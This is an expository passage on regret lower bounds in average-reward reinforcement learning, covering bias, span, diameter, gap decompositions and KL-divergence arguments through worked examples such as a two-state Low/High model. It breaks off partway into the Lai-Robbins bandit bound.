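# Regret lower bounds in average-reward reinforcement learning

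## The learning problem and what a regret lower bound says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, finds out how to act from the rewards its actions bring. In the average-reward version of the problem, the learner acts in an unknown environment forever and is judged by its long-run reward per step. An action may look poor after ten tries only because of bad luck. The learner can find out only by taking the action again, and it loses reward if the action really is poor. Regret is the total reward the learner loses in this way, compared with someone who knew the environment from the start.

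A regret lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm in some broad class must have at least a certain amount of regret, whereas an upper bound is a guarantee for one algorithm. Researchers use lower bounds to judge whether an algorithm leaves room for improvement and to learn which features of an environment make it hard. The theory began with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Boone (2024), in *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes*, traces it back at least to Vogel's work on two-armed bandits in 1960, and credits Lai and Robbins (1985) with the first bound for a fixed environment. The first such bound for a wide class of environments with changing states came forty years later, in Boone and Maillard's *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

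### Gain, bias and span

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states and a set of actions in each state. Each pair $(s,a)$ of a state and an action has a random reward with mean $r(s,a)$ and a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each state $s'$. The reward and next state depend only on the current pair. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 except where an example uses other numbers. The learner sees its state at every step and knows which actions exist, but it does not know $r$ or $p$.

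A policy $\pi$ is a fixed rule that picks an action $\pi(s)$ in each state and ignores the past. Its gain is its average reward per step in the long run:

$$g^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_s\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $s$ the starting state. Write $g^*$ for the highest gain of any policy.

Take a machine that is either working or broken. While it works it earns 1 per step and breaks down with probability 1/10. While it is broken it earns nothing, and there are two ways to repair it: the quick method succeeds with probability 1/10 at each step, the slow one with probability 1/20. To find the gain of a policy here, it is enough to know how much time the machine spends in each state. The stationary distribution $\mu^\pi$ gives these long-run shares of time. It is the set of weights, summing to one, for which the flow into every state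 equals the flow out:

$$\mu^\pi(s')=\sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,p(s'\mid s,\pi(s)),\qquad g^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,r(s,\pi(s)).$$

With the quick method, breakdowns and repairs balance when the machine works half the time, so the gain is 1/2. With the slow method, the machine works a third of the time, so the gain is 1/3. The quick method is therefore optimal, and $g^*=1/2$.

The gain leaves out the start. A machine that begins in working order earns more in its first steps than one that begins broken, though both settle at 1/2. The bias function records this head start, as the total reward above the long-run average:

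$$b^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^\pi_s\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \big(R_t-g^\pi\big)\Big].$$

(If the process cycles, this sum can oscillate for ever, and the definition then uses the average of the partial sums.) Only differences matter much: as *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) reads it, the difference between the bias of two states is the advantage of starting in one and not the other. Under quick repair the machine that starts in working order is ahead by 1 at the first step, by 0.8 on average at the second, by 0.64 at the third, and so on, which adds up to 5. The optimal bias $b^*$ is therefore $+2.5$ for the working state and $-2.5$ for the broken one. Its span,

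$$\mathrm{sp}(b^*)=\max_s b^*(s)-\min_s b^*(s),$$

is 5. It is the most that a bad starting position can cost an optimal player.

A second number measures the environment without looking at rewards. The diameter is the longest expected travel time between two states, when for each trip one uses the fastest policy for that trip:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi_s\big[\text{number of steps to reach } s'\big].$$

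For the machine, $D=10$ in either direction. When rewards lie in $[0,1]$, the span cannot exceed the diameter, because from a badly placed state one can travel to a well placed one and play optimally from there. The trip takes at most $D$ steps on average and forgoes at most 1 in reward per step. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) has a sharper version that counts only trips towards the best-placed state. The span can also be far smaller than the diameter. For example, if every state-action pair in a large maze has the same reward, the span is 0 however long the corridors are.

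### Regret, and why the benchmark is $T g^*$

The regret after $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[T g^*-\sum_{t=1}^T R_t\Big].$$

The true optimum for exactly $T$ steps can differ from $T g^*$ because it depends on the starting state and on the deadline. A player who knows that the end is near can take a one-off reward and ignore the consequences. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) shows that no learner can expect to earn more than $Tg^*+\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$, while the best fixed policy earns at least $Tg^*-\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$. So $T g^*$ differs from the true optimum by at most the span, which does not grow with $T$. Regret can even be slightly negative. For example, someone who runs the machine optimally from working order has a regret of about $-2.5$.

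Expected regret grows more slowly than $T$ exactly when the learner's expected average reward approaches $g^*$. A learner that achieves this in every model of a class is a no-regret learner for that class. Some theorems bound the regret with high probability rather than in expectation. Boone objects in his thesis that there is rarely a canonical choice for the acceptable probability of error.

The average-reward setting has neither resets nor discounting, so a single action can have permanent consequences. In episodic learning, the environment restarts every $H$ steps, so a mistake affects at most one episode. Discounting also limits the damage, because later rewards count for less and only a finite number of steps effectively matters. The average-reward problem is therefore harder, and Ortner (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, points out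 that regret guarantees for the setting without resets carry over easily to the episodic setting, but not the other way round.

### Which environments a learner can recover in

Every theorem in the field assumes something about how easily the learner can move between states, and the main assumptions can be ordered from strongest to weakest.

The most restrictive class is the ergodic models, in which every policy keeps returning to every state and no policy makes the process cycle with a fixed period. The machine is ergodic because it repeatedly breaks down and is repaired, whatever the repair method, so the learner sees both states without having to seek them out.

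Recurrent models drop the condition about cycles. For example, a model with two states that alternate is recurrent but not ergodic. Boone's thesis criticizes papers for often writing "ergodic" where they mean "recurrent", but the distinction matters little, because adding a small probability of staying in place at each step removes the cycles without changing the optimal policies.

A model is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other. This is a much weaker condition than recurrence. For example, suppose two rooms are joined by an unlocked door, and at each step the learner can stay or cross. The policy that always stays never reaches the other room, so the model is not recurrent, but it is communicating because the learner can cross whenever it chooses. A model is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

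Weakly communicating models also allow states that the process leaves for good under every policy. If the two rooms had an entrance hall that the learner left at the first step and could never re-enter, the diameter would be infinite, but this would do no harm because the learner never needs to return to the hall. Some papers assume a *unichain* model instead, in which each policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Such a model is always weakly communicating.

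Learning can become impossible under weaker assumptions than this, as an example with two doors shows. The learner stands in front of a left door and a right door. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a room that always gives 0, and neither room has an exit. The room with reward 1 is on the left in world L and on the right in world R. The learner may know all of this except which world it is in.

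The algorithm has observed nothing before its first move, so it takes the left door with the same probability $q$ in both worlds. Over the $T$ steps behind the door, its expected loss is $(1-q)T$ in world L and $qT$ in world R. The two losses add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. A coin flip has expected loss $T/2$ in both worlds, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, state the same example with a prior: if each door is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has expected regret below $T/2$.

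One step later the learner knows exactly which world it is in, but the knowledge no longer helps. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) attributes the failure to the fact that every policy visits the deciding state only once. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that sublinear regret requires an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

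*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups the alternatives to assuming that the learner can return to earlier states into resets, prior knowledge, outside help and a change in the definition of regret. The last compares the learner with an optimal player only on the states that the learner reaches. By that standard, a learner in the bad room performs perfectly because every action there is equally good, so this definition is unsuitable here.

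If each room instead has an exit back to the doors that opens with probability 1/50 at each step, a wrong first choice loses about fifty steps of reward, whether $T$ is a thousand or a billion. The diameter $D$ appears in regret bounds because an exploratory mistake can take up to $D$ steps to undo. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced the diameter for this purpose in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* and wrote that a finite one "seems necessary" for interesting bounds. The entrance hall example shows that this requirement is slightly too strong and that weak communication is enough.

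### Two orders of choosing

Lower bounds come in two kinds, and the difference lies in what one fixes first.

An instance-dependent bound fixes the model. Take a learner that does acceptably well across a whole class of models, take one model $M$ in the class, and only then let the number of steps grow. The theorem of Boone and Maillard has this form:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T;M)}{\log T}\ \ge\ K(M).$$

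The constant $K(M)$ measures how hard the model $M$ is to learn, given the class. The bound is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee a minimum regret at any specific $T$.

A worst-case bound, also called minimax, fixes the horizon. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any $S,A\ge 10$, any $D\ge 20\log_A S$ and any $T\ge DSA$, there is a model with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ on which

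$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \ge\ 0.015\,\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and 200,000 steps, the unavoidable loss is 300. In this bound, the bad model is chosen after the algorithm and $T$, so it may be different for a different $T$.

This is why $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ do not contradict each other. The simplest case is a single state with two actions whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$. To tell them apart, a learner needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ tries of the worse one, each of which costs $\Delta$, so the total is about $1/\Delta$. It also cannot lose more than $\Delta T$, which is the price of being wrong at every step. The loss is then roughly the smaller of the two numbers, leaving out constants and the logarithm:

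| Steps $T$ | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=0.01$ | $\Delta=0.001$ | Largest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Within each column, the loss eventually stops growing as $T$ increases, or grows like $\log T/\Delta$ if the logarithm is included. This is the instance-dependent view. The largest entry in each row is $\sqrt T$, and it appears in a different column each time because the difference that causes the most loss is always about $1/\sqrt T$, which is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. On any fixed model, a good learner's loss therefore need not keep growing like $\sqrt T$.

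One algorithm can satisfy both kinds of guarantee at once. For UCRL2, which acts as if the most favourable model compatible with its data were true, Jaksch and colleagues prove regret of at most $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$ in every model of diameter $D$. They also prove expected regret of at most

$$34^2\,\frac{D^2S^2A\log T}{g^*-g_2}$$

plus terms that do not grow with $T$, where $g_2$ is the gain of the best policy that falls short of $g^*$. As $g_2$ approaches $g^*$ the second guarantee becomes useless and the first takes over.

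### What a bound needs besides a model

A regret lower bound for one model in isolation is always trivial, because for any model we can build a learner that has almost no regret on it. On the machine with the two repair methods, a learner that ignores the data and always uses the quick method has regret at most 5, the span, for every $T$. If we swap the success rates of the two methods, the same learner earns 1/3 per step where 1/2 is possible, so it loses about $T/6$.

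In the two-door example, World L alone is trivial because the learner only has to go left. The learner fails because L and R are both possible. The feasibility of learning and the size of any lower bound both depend on the set of models the learner has to consider.

Every bound therefore applies to a class of possible models, which Boone and Maillard describe as the assumptions the learner makes about its hidden environment. A worst-case bound restricts only this class and holds for any learner, because a learner specialised for one model does worse in another and the bound takes the largest regret over the class. The class might consist of all models with diameter at most $D$ or, as in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), all weakly communicating models with span at most $c$.

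An instance-dependent bound concerns a single model, so it must explicitly exclude learners specialized to that model. The usual condition is consistency, which requires the learner's regret to grow more slowly than every positive power of $T$ in every model of the class. (Boone's thesis calls this "strongly consistent" and uses "consistent" for regret that merely grows more slowly than $T$.) In an example from Boone and Maillard, an environment has two loops of five states, with an average reward per step of 2 on the inner loop and 1 on the outer loop. A rival model has the same inner loop, but its outer loop gives 2.1. A learner that stays on the inner loop forever is optimal in the first model and loses 0.1 per step in the second, yet its data look the same in both. A consistent learner has to do well in the rival model too, so even in the first model it must keep taking some steps on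 the outer loop.

Enlarging the class of models can raise either kind of bound but never lower it, because it only adds alternative models that the learner must handle. A learner that knows beforehand that all transitions are deterministic may beat a bound proved for all communicating models without contradicting it.

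## Writing regret as a count of suboptimal actions

Regret is the difference between two reward totals, which is hard to bound from below directly. Arguments about evidence only give a minimum number of times that a learner must take certain actions. Proofs of regret lower bounds therefore begin by rewriting regret as a weighted count of the learner's actions, with a fixed weight for each action in each state. In a model with several states, this weight usually differs from the immediate reward lost by taking the action.

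We can check every formula by hand in a small model that resembles the repair machine. It has two states, Low and High, and a step earns 0 in Low and 1 in High. High falls back to Low with probability 0.5. In Low, the learner chooses between action $a$, which moves up to High with probability 0.5, and action $b$, which does so with probability 0.4; otherwise the process stays in Low. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, so it cannot tell at the outset that $a$ is better.

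### The optimality equation

In a communicating model, the optimal gain and the optimal bias satisfy the following equation in every state $s$:

$$g^*+b^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b^*(s')\Big].$$

The left side is the average reward per step plus the head start that $s$ gives. The right side is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected head start of the next state.

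Let $h=b^*(\text{High})-b^*(\text{Low})$ and suppose that $a$ is the best action. Subtracting $b^*(\text{Low})$ from the equation for Low gives $g^*=0.5h$, and subtracting $b^*(\text{High})$ from the equation for High gives $g^*=1-0.5h$. So $h=1$, $g^*=0.5$, and the span is 1. Action $b$ would give only $0.4h=0.4$ on the right-hand side for Low, so $a$ does attain the maximum. The span is this small because under $a$ the next state is equally likely to be High or Low from either state, so starting in High adds one unit of reward at the first step and nothing after that.

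Boone's thesis proves that the equation has a solution by starting from any policy and improving it step by step. If the policy's gain depends on the starting state, the proof replaces it with one that travels to the part of the model where the original policy earns most, which is possible because the model is communicating. If the gain is the same everywhere, the proof puts the policy's gain and bias into the equation and switches to any action that gives more than the policy's current choice. Every change raises the gain, or keeps the gain and raises the bias, so no policy can come up twice. Since there are finitely many policies, the process must stop, and it can only stop at a solution.

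Starting from "always $b$", the procedure computes a gain of $4/9$ and a head start of $10/9$ for High. In Low, action $a$ then gives $0.5\times10/9\approx0.556$, against $0.444$ for $b$, so the procedure switches to $a$ and stops.

### The gap, and the sum over time

The gap of a pair is the amount by which it falls short of the maximum:

$$\Delta(s,a)=g^*+b^*(s)-r(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b^*(s').$$

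The gap is never negative, and it is zero for the actions that attain the maximum. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) interprets it as the long-term regret from choosing $a$ once in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. In the example, $b$ reaches High with probability 0.4 and $a$ reaches it with probability 0.5, and being in High is worth 1 more than being in Low. So the gap of $b$ is $0.1\times1=0.1$. Action $a$ and the only action in High have gap 0.

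To get from gaps to regret, rearrange the definition so that the reward stands alone. If the learner is in state $S_t$ at step $t$ and takes action $A_t$, its expected reward is

$$r(S_t,A_t)=g^*-\Delta(S_t,A_t)+b^*(S_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[b^*(S_{t+1})\mid S_t,A_t\big].$$

Now add this up for $t=1,\dots,T$ and take expectations. The term $b^*(S_2)$ enters with a minus sign at step 1 and a plus sign at step 2, so it cancels, as do all the others except the two at the ends:

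$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\,\Delta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[b^*(S_{T+1})]-b^*(S_1),$$

where $N_T(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner takes $a$ in $s$ during the first $T$ steps and $S_1$ is a fixed starting state. The two leftover terms differ by at most the span, which gives the form that Boone and Maillard state:

$$\Big|\mathrm{Reg}(T)-\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\,\Delta(s,a)\Big|\le \mathrm{sp}(b^*).$$

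This holds for every learner and every $T$ in a communicating model. Consistency plays no part in it.

The leftover in the exact identity is $b^*$ at the end minus $b^*$ at the start, but Boone's thesis and the one-line proof by Boone and Maillard reverse the sign. The repair machine example confirms the sign in the formula above, since optimal play from working order has no gaps to add up and a regret of about $-2.5$, as the formula gives. The error does not affect the bound, which depends only on the size of the leftover.

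The error is harmless in an instance-dependent bound, since a constant divided by $\log T$ vanishes as $T$ grows, but it can matter in a worst-case bound at short horizons. With ten states, ten actions and the shortest horizon that Jaksch and colleagues allow, $T=DSA$, their lower bound equals $1.5D$, and the span can be as large as $D$.

Proofs use the inequality in both directions. Read one way, a lower limit on the number of tries gives a lower limit on regret. Read the other way, low regret limits the number of tries:

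$$\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)+\mathrm{sp}(b^*)}{\Delta(s,a)}\qquad\text{if }\Delta(s,a)>0.$$

A learner with regret 30 in the Low/High model has therefore tried $b$ at most 310 times on average. Boone and Maillard use this step to show that, in every model of the class, the number of times a consistent learner takes each action with a positive gap grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. The minimum number of times it must try $b$ depends on how much evidence each try gives.

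The sum of the gaps is also much less noisy than the regret of a single run. Boone's thesis objects that raw regret depends on events beyond the learner's control. Suppose a learner takes $a$ in Low for 10,000 steps. Its rewards after the first step are independent coin flips, so their total has a standard deviation of 50, although the learner has made no mistake. Another learner that takes $b$ 500 times loses 50 on average, which is the same size as this noise, so a single run would hardly tell the two apart. The sums of their gaps are exactly 0 and 50. Researchers call such a sum a pseudo-regret, although Boone and Maillard note that the term has no agreed definition. Computing it requires the true model, so an analyst can use it but the learner cannot.

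### Flow balance and the second cost formula

The visit counts in the identity cannot be arbitrary, because a learner has to arrive in a state before it can act there. An occupation measure is a non-negative weight $\mu(s,a)$ on each pair that respects this. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is the condition for a stationary distribution, with outflow on the left and inflow on the right, except that it tracks actions as well as states and the weights need not sum to one. Boone and Maillard call weights that satisfy it an invariant measure.

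In the Low/High model, balance requires $0.5\,\mu(\text{High})=0.5\,\mu(\text{Low},a)+0.4\,\mu(\text{Low},b)$. Ten tries of $b$ and no tries of $a$, for example, go with eight steps in High.

Real visit counts come very close to balance, because every visit to a state except one at the very start follows an arrival from somewhere. In expectation,

$$\sum_a\mathbb{E}[N_T(s',a)]-\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\,p(s'\mid s,a)=\Pr(S_1=s')-\Pr(S_{T+1}=s').$$

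The imbalance in a state is therefore at most 1, however long the learner runs.

For balanced weights there is a second way to compute the cost, which replaces each gap with the plain shortfall $g^*-r(s,a)$. The definition of the gap gives

$$g^*-r(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b^*(s')-b^*(s).$$

Multiply by $\mu(s,a)$, sum over all pairs, and collect the terms that contain $b^*(s')$ for each state $s'$:

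$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\big(g^*-r(s,a)\big)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\Delta(s,a)+\sum_{s'}b^*(s')\Big[\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)p(s'\mid s,a)-\sum_a\mu(s',a)\Big].$$

The bracket is inflow minus outflow, which is zero for an occupation measure, so the total gap equals the total shortfall. For the ten tries of $b$ and eight steps in High, the gaps add up to $10\times0.1=1$ and the shortfalls add up to $10\times0.5-8\times0.5=1$. If we replace $\mu$ with actual visit counts, the bracket is the small imbalance computed above, and the last sum becomes the leftover term in the regret identity.

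The proof needs nothing from $b^*$ except that it is a function of the state. This is useful because the optimality equation can have several solutions that differ by more than a constant. Boone's thesis has an example with two states, 0 and 1. Staying put earns 2 in either state, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3, and moving back earns 0. The optimal gain is 2, and there are two policies whose bias solves the equation:

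| Policy | Bias in state 0 | Bias in state 1 | Gap of moving from 0 to 1 | Gap of moving from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle in state 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The gap of a single move depends on the solution, but the gaps over a round trip sum to 1 in both rows. The shortfalls over the round trip also sum to 1, since $(2-3)+(2-0)=1$. The span changes from 1 to 2, and the error term in the regret identity changes too. Boone and Maillard remove the ambiguity by taking the largest bias of any gain-optimal policy in each state, which here gives the first row. Ok and colleagues pick an optimal policy arbitrarily when the bias is not unique. They mostly work with ergodic models, where $b^*$ is unique up to a constant, so the gaps are unique.

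### Choosing between the two formulas

The gap formula is better for proving lower bounds on regret. All its terms are non-negative, so one can lower-bound the visits to a few suboptimal state-action pairs and drop the other terms. Optimal actions, which a good learner takes on nearly all of its $T$ steps, contribute nothing to the sum. In ergodic models, Ok and colleagues can minimize the weighted sum of gaps without imposing flow balance, because optimal play keeps returning to every state and makes up any missing flow without adding regret.

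Counting suboptimal actions this way requires solving for $b^*$ first. The shortfall formula needs only $g^*$ and the rewards, but its terms can be negative, and only their total under the balance condition is meaningful. In the Low/High model, a step in High has shortfall $-0.5$, so minimizing the total shortfall without the balance condition could put unlimited weight on High and give a useless bound of minus infinity.

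The shortfall formula is convenient when the transitions are deterministic, because every fixed policy then ends up repeating a cycle, and the regret of one lap is the cycle's length times the difference between $g^*$ and the cycle's average reward. Tranos and Proutiere (2021) write their lower bound in this form in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*. When no two cycles share a state, balance forces equal weight on every state-action pair of a cycle, so their problem has one unknown per cycle. In the example with two five-state loops that average 2 and 1, a lap of the outer loop adds $5\times(2-1)=5$ to the regret, which we can calculate without computing a bias. Boone and Maillard write their own bound with gaps, and they show that it reproduces Tranos and Proutiere's bound by using the fact that gaps and shortfalls give the same regret over a lap.

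It also gives the loss of any fixed policy $\pi$ that has a single stationary distribution. The shortfalls, weighted by the policy's long-run visit frequencies, sum to $g^*-g^\pi$, so the gaps with the same weights do too. Boone uses this in the 2025 paper to rewrite the constant $K(M)$ as a search over policies.

### The running example at two speeds

We can check the gap formula on the policy that always plays $b$. Balance requires $0.5\,\mu(\text{High})=0.4\,\mu(\text{Low})$, so the process spends $5/9\approx0.556$ of its time in Low and $0.444$ in High. The gain is $0.444$, and the loss per step is $0.5-0.444=0.0556$. The gap formula gives the same loss, since $0.556$ of the steps use $b$, each with a gap of $0.1$.

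This calculation counts visits under the policy that always plays $b$, but it must compute the gap from the optimal bias. If we use the bias of the "always $b$" policy instead, High has a bias advantage of $10/9$, action $a$ appears better than $b$ by $0.111$, and we get an incorrect loss of $0.556\times0.111=0.0617$.

If every probability of changing state is divided by ten, High falls to Low with probability 0.05, $a$ moves up with probability 0.05, and $b$ moves up with probability 0.04. The rewards stay the same. The equation for Low becomes $g^*=0.05h$ and the equation for High becomes $g^*=1-0.05h$, so $g^*$ is still 0.5 but $h$ is 10.

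| | Original | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of High falling to Low | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability that $a$ moves up | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability that $b$ moves up | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Optimal gain $g^*$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Span of $b^*$ | 1 | 10 |
| Diameter $D$ | 2 | 20 |
| Gap of $b$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of time in Low if always $b$ | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Loss per step if always $b$ | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |

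The gap is the difference in the chance of moving up times the value of being in High, which is $0.1\times1$ in the original model and $0.01\times10$ in the slow one. A learner that takes $b$ a hundred times therefore loses about 10 in either model, though the uncertainty in that figure rises from 1 to 10. Noticing that $b$ is worse is much harder in the slow model, because telling 0.04 from 0.05 takes many more tries than telling 0.4 from 0.5.

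### Two mistakes

A common mistake is to use the difference in immediate reward as the gap. This is correct for a bandit, which has only one state, so the next-state terms are the same for every action. In the Low/High model, both actions in Low earn 0, so this shortcut gives $b$ a gap of zero, and any lower bound built on it is also zero. The shortcut can even give a negative gap. In the model with states 0 and 1, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3 and staying in 0 earns 2, so the shortcut gives a gap of $-1$. The true gap is 0 with the first row's bias, because the extra unit of reward only makes up for being in a worse state afterwards.

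The other mistake is to assume that a learner can take every zero-gap action arbitrarily often. Boone and Maillard call a state-action pair weakly optimal if its gap is zero, and optimal if some gain-optimal policy keeps returning to it forever. Every optimal pair is weakly optimal. If its gap were positive, the policy that keeps returning to it would incur that gap on a fixed share of its steps, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$, which is impossible for a policy with gain $g^*$.

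The converse is false. With the first row's bias, moving from 0 to 1 has zero gap, yet no gain-optimal policy makes that move repeatedly. To make it again, the learner must first return to 0, and the return has a gap of 1. Making the move a thousand times therefore adds at least 999 to the sum of gaps.

Boone and Maillard prove a general version of this. In any communicating model there are constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every learner and every $T$,

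$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps on pairs that are not optimal}\big]\le\alpha\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)+\beta.$$

The reason is that a learner that takes only zero-gap actions eventually uses only optimal pairs, after a number of steps whose expectation depends only on the model. To use any other pair again, it has to take an action with a positive gap. By the regret identity, this adds to its regret. A learner whose regret grows like $\log T$ can therefore take a zero-gap action outside the optimal pairs only on the order of $\log T$ times, and can collect only that much evidence about it. A bound that ignores these limits on visit counts can be too low.

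## How much evidence a learner needs before it can dismiss an action

Each try of $b$ in the Low/High model adds 0.1 to the regret on average, so the regret depends on how often a learner tries $b$ before giving it up. That number depends on what the learner would lose by giving up wrongly. Suppose $b$ is the better action, but bad luck makes the learner abandon it early with probability $q$. The learner then loses a fixed amount per step for the rest of the run, so its expected loss is about $qT$. To keep this loss small, it must reduce $q$ to about $1/T$. This requires data that are about $T$ times as likely if $b$ is worse as if $b$ is better, or evidence of size $\log T$ on a logarithmic scale (natural logarithm, here and below).

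The proof of every instance-dependent lower bound compares the true model $M$ with an alternative model $M'$, in which a different policy is best, and shows that a learner cannot achieve low regret in both without gathering enough evidence to tell them apart.

### Evidence as a log-likelihood ratio

Suppose the Low/High model, where $b$ moves up with probability 0.4, is the true one. In a rival model, $b$ moves up with probability 0.6 and is therefore better than $a$. A try of $b$ that fails to move up has probability 0.6 in the true model and 0.4 in the rival, so it adds $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ to the evidence for the true model. A success subtracts 0.405. Failures are more common in the true model, so each try adds $0.6\times0.405-0.4\times0.405=0.0811$ on average.

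This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true distribution $P$ from the rival distribution $P'$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P'(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters, because the data come from the first one. For outcomes with two possible values, whose probabilities are $p,1-p$ and $q,1-q$, the formula becomes

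$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Now take a whole run of $T$ steps. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factors: the probabilities of the learner's choices, of the rewards and of the next states. The learner chooses from its history alone, without knowing which model it is in, so the factors for its choices are the same in $M$ and $M'$ and cancel in the ratio. The total evidence is therefore

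$$L_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\log\frac{p(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)\,f(R_t\mid S_t,A_t)}{p'(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)\,f'(R_t\mid S_t,A_t)},$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the reward distributions in the two models, and each model draws the reward and the next state independently. Every visit to a pair $(s,a)$ adds the same expected amount, whatever happened before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L_T]=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(s,a)]\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M'),$$

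where $\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}$ is the divergence between the next-state distributions plus the divergence between the reward distributions. In the Low/High example, only tries of $b$ contribute. A learner that tries $b$ 500 times collects evidence of 40.5 on average, and its steps on $a$ add nothing, however many there are.

### From evidence to behavior

Suppose a learner behaves one way in $M$ and another way in $M'$. Its behavior can only depend on its data, so the data must differ enough to produce the change. A change of measure turns this into an inequality. Let $U$ be any positive number that we can compute from the history, such as one plus a visit count. If we reweight each history by how likely it is in $M'$ compared with $M$, an average under $M$ becomes an average under $M'$:

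$$\mathbb{E}_{M'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_M\big[U\,e^{-L_T}\big].$$

The two sides are equal if both models allow the same histories. Any histories that only $M'$ allows add to the left side.

Since $U e^{-L_T}=e^{\log U-L_T}$ and the exponential function is convex, the right side is at least $\exp(\mathbb{E}_M[\log U]-\mathbb{E}_M[L_T])$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L_T]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_M[\log U]-\log\mathbb{E}_{M'}[U].$$

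It remains to choose $U$. Let $Z$ be any quantity between 0 and 1 that the history determines, such as the share of steps on one action, and let $p$ and $q$ be its averages in $M$ and $M'$. Set $U=\lambda+Z$ for some $\lambda>0$. The logarithm is concave, so $\log(\lambda+Z)\ge Z\log(\lambda+1)+(1-Z)\log\lambda$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L_T]\ \ge\ p\log(\lambda+1)+(1-p)\log\lambda-\log(\lambda+q).$$

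If $p>q$, the choice $\lambda=q(1-p)/(p-q)$ makes the right side exactly $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$. If $p<q$, we can use $1-Z$ instead of $Z$. So for every learner and every such $Z$,

$$\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(s,a)]\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M')\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ \ge\ (1-p)\log\frac1{1-q}-\log 2.$$

The last step drops the term $p\log(1/q)$, which is not negative, and uses the fact that $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is at least $-\log 2$.

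Boone and Maillard use this choice of $\lambda$ when $Z$ is the indicator of an event. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves the inequality for bandits with any $Z$ between 0 and 1. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which no summary of the data can separate two models better than the data themselves.

If the learner rarely does something in $M$, so that $p$ is close to 0, and fails to do it in $M'$ with probability only about $1/T$, the right side is about $\log T$. The remaining step is to find a $Z$ for which low regret guarantees both conditions.

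### The bandit bound of Lai and Robbins

A bandit is an MDP with one state, so each action (or arm) $a$ is described by its reward distribution $\nu_a$, with mean $\mu_a$. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean, and let $a$ be an arm with $\mu_a<\mu^*$. The rival bandit differs only in the distribution of $a$, which is some $\nu_a'$ in the class with mean $\mu_a'>\mu^*$. This makes $a$ the best arm in the rival.

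Garivier and colleagues take $Z=N_T(a)/T$, the share of steps on arm $a$. Only arm $a$ differs between the models, so the sum on the left has one term:

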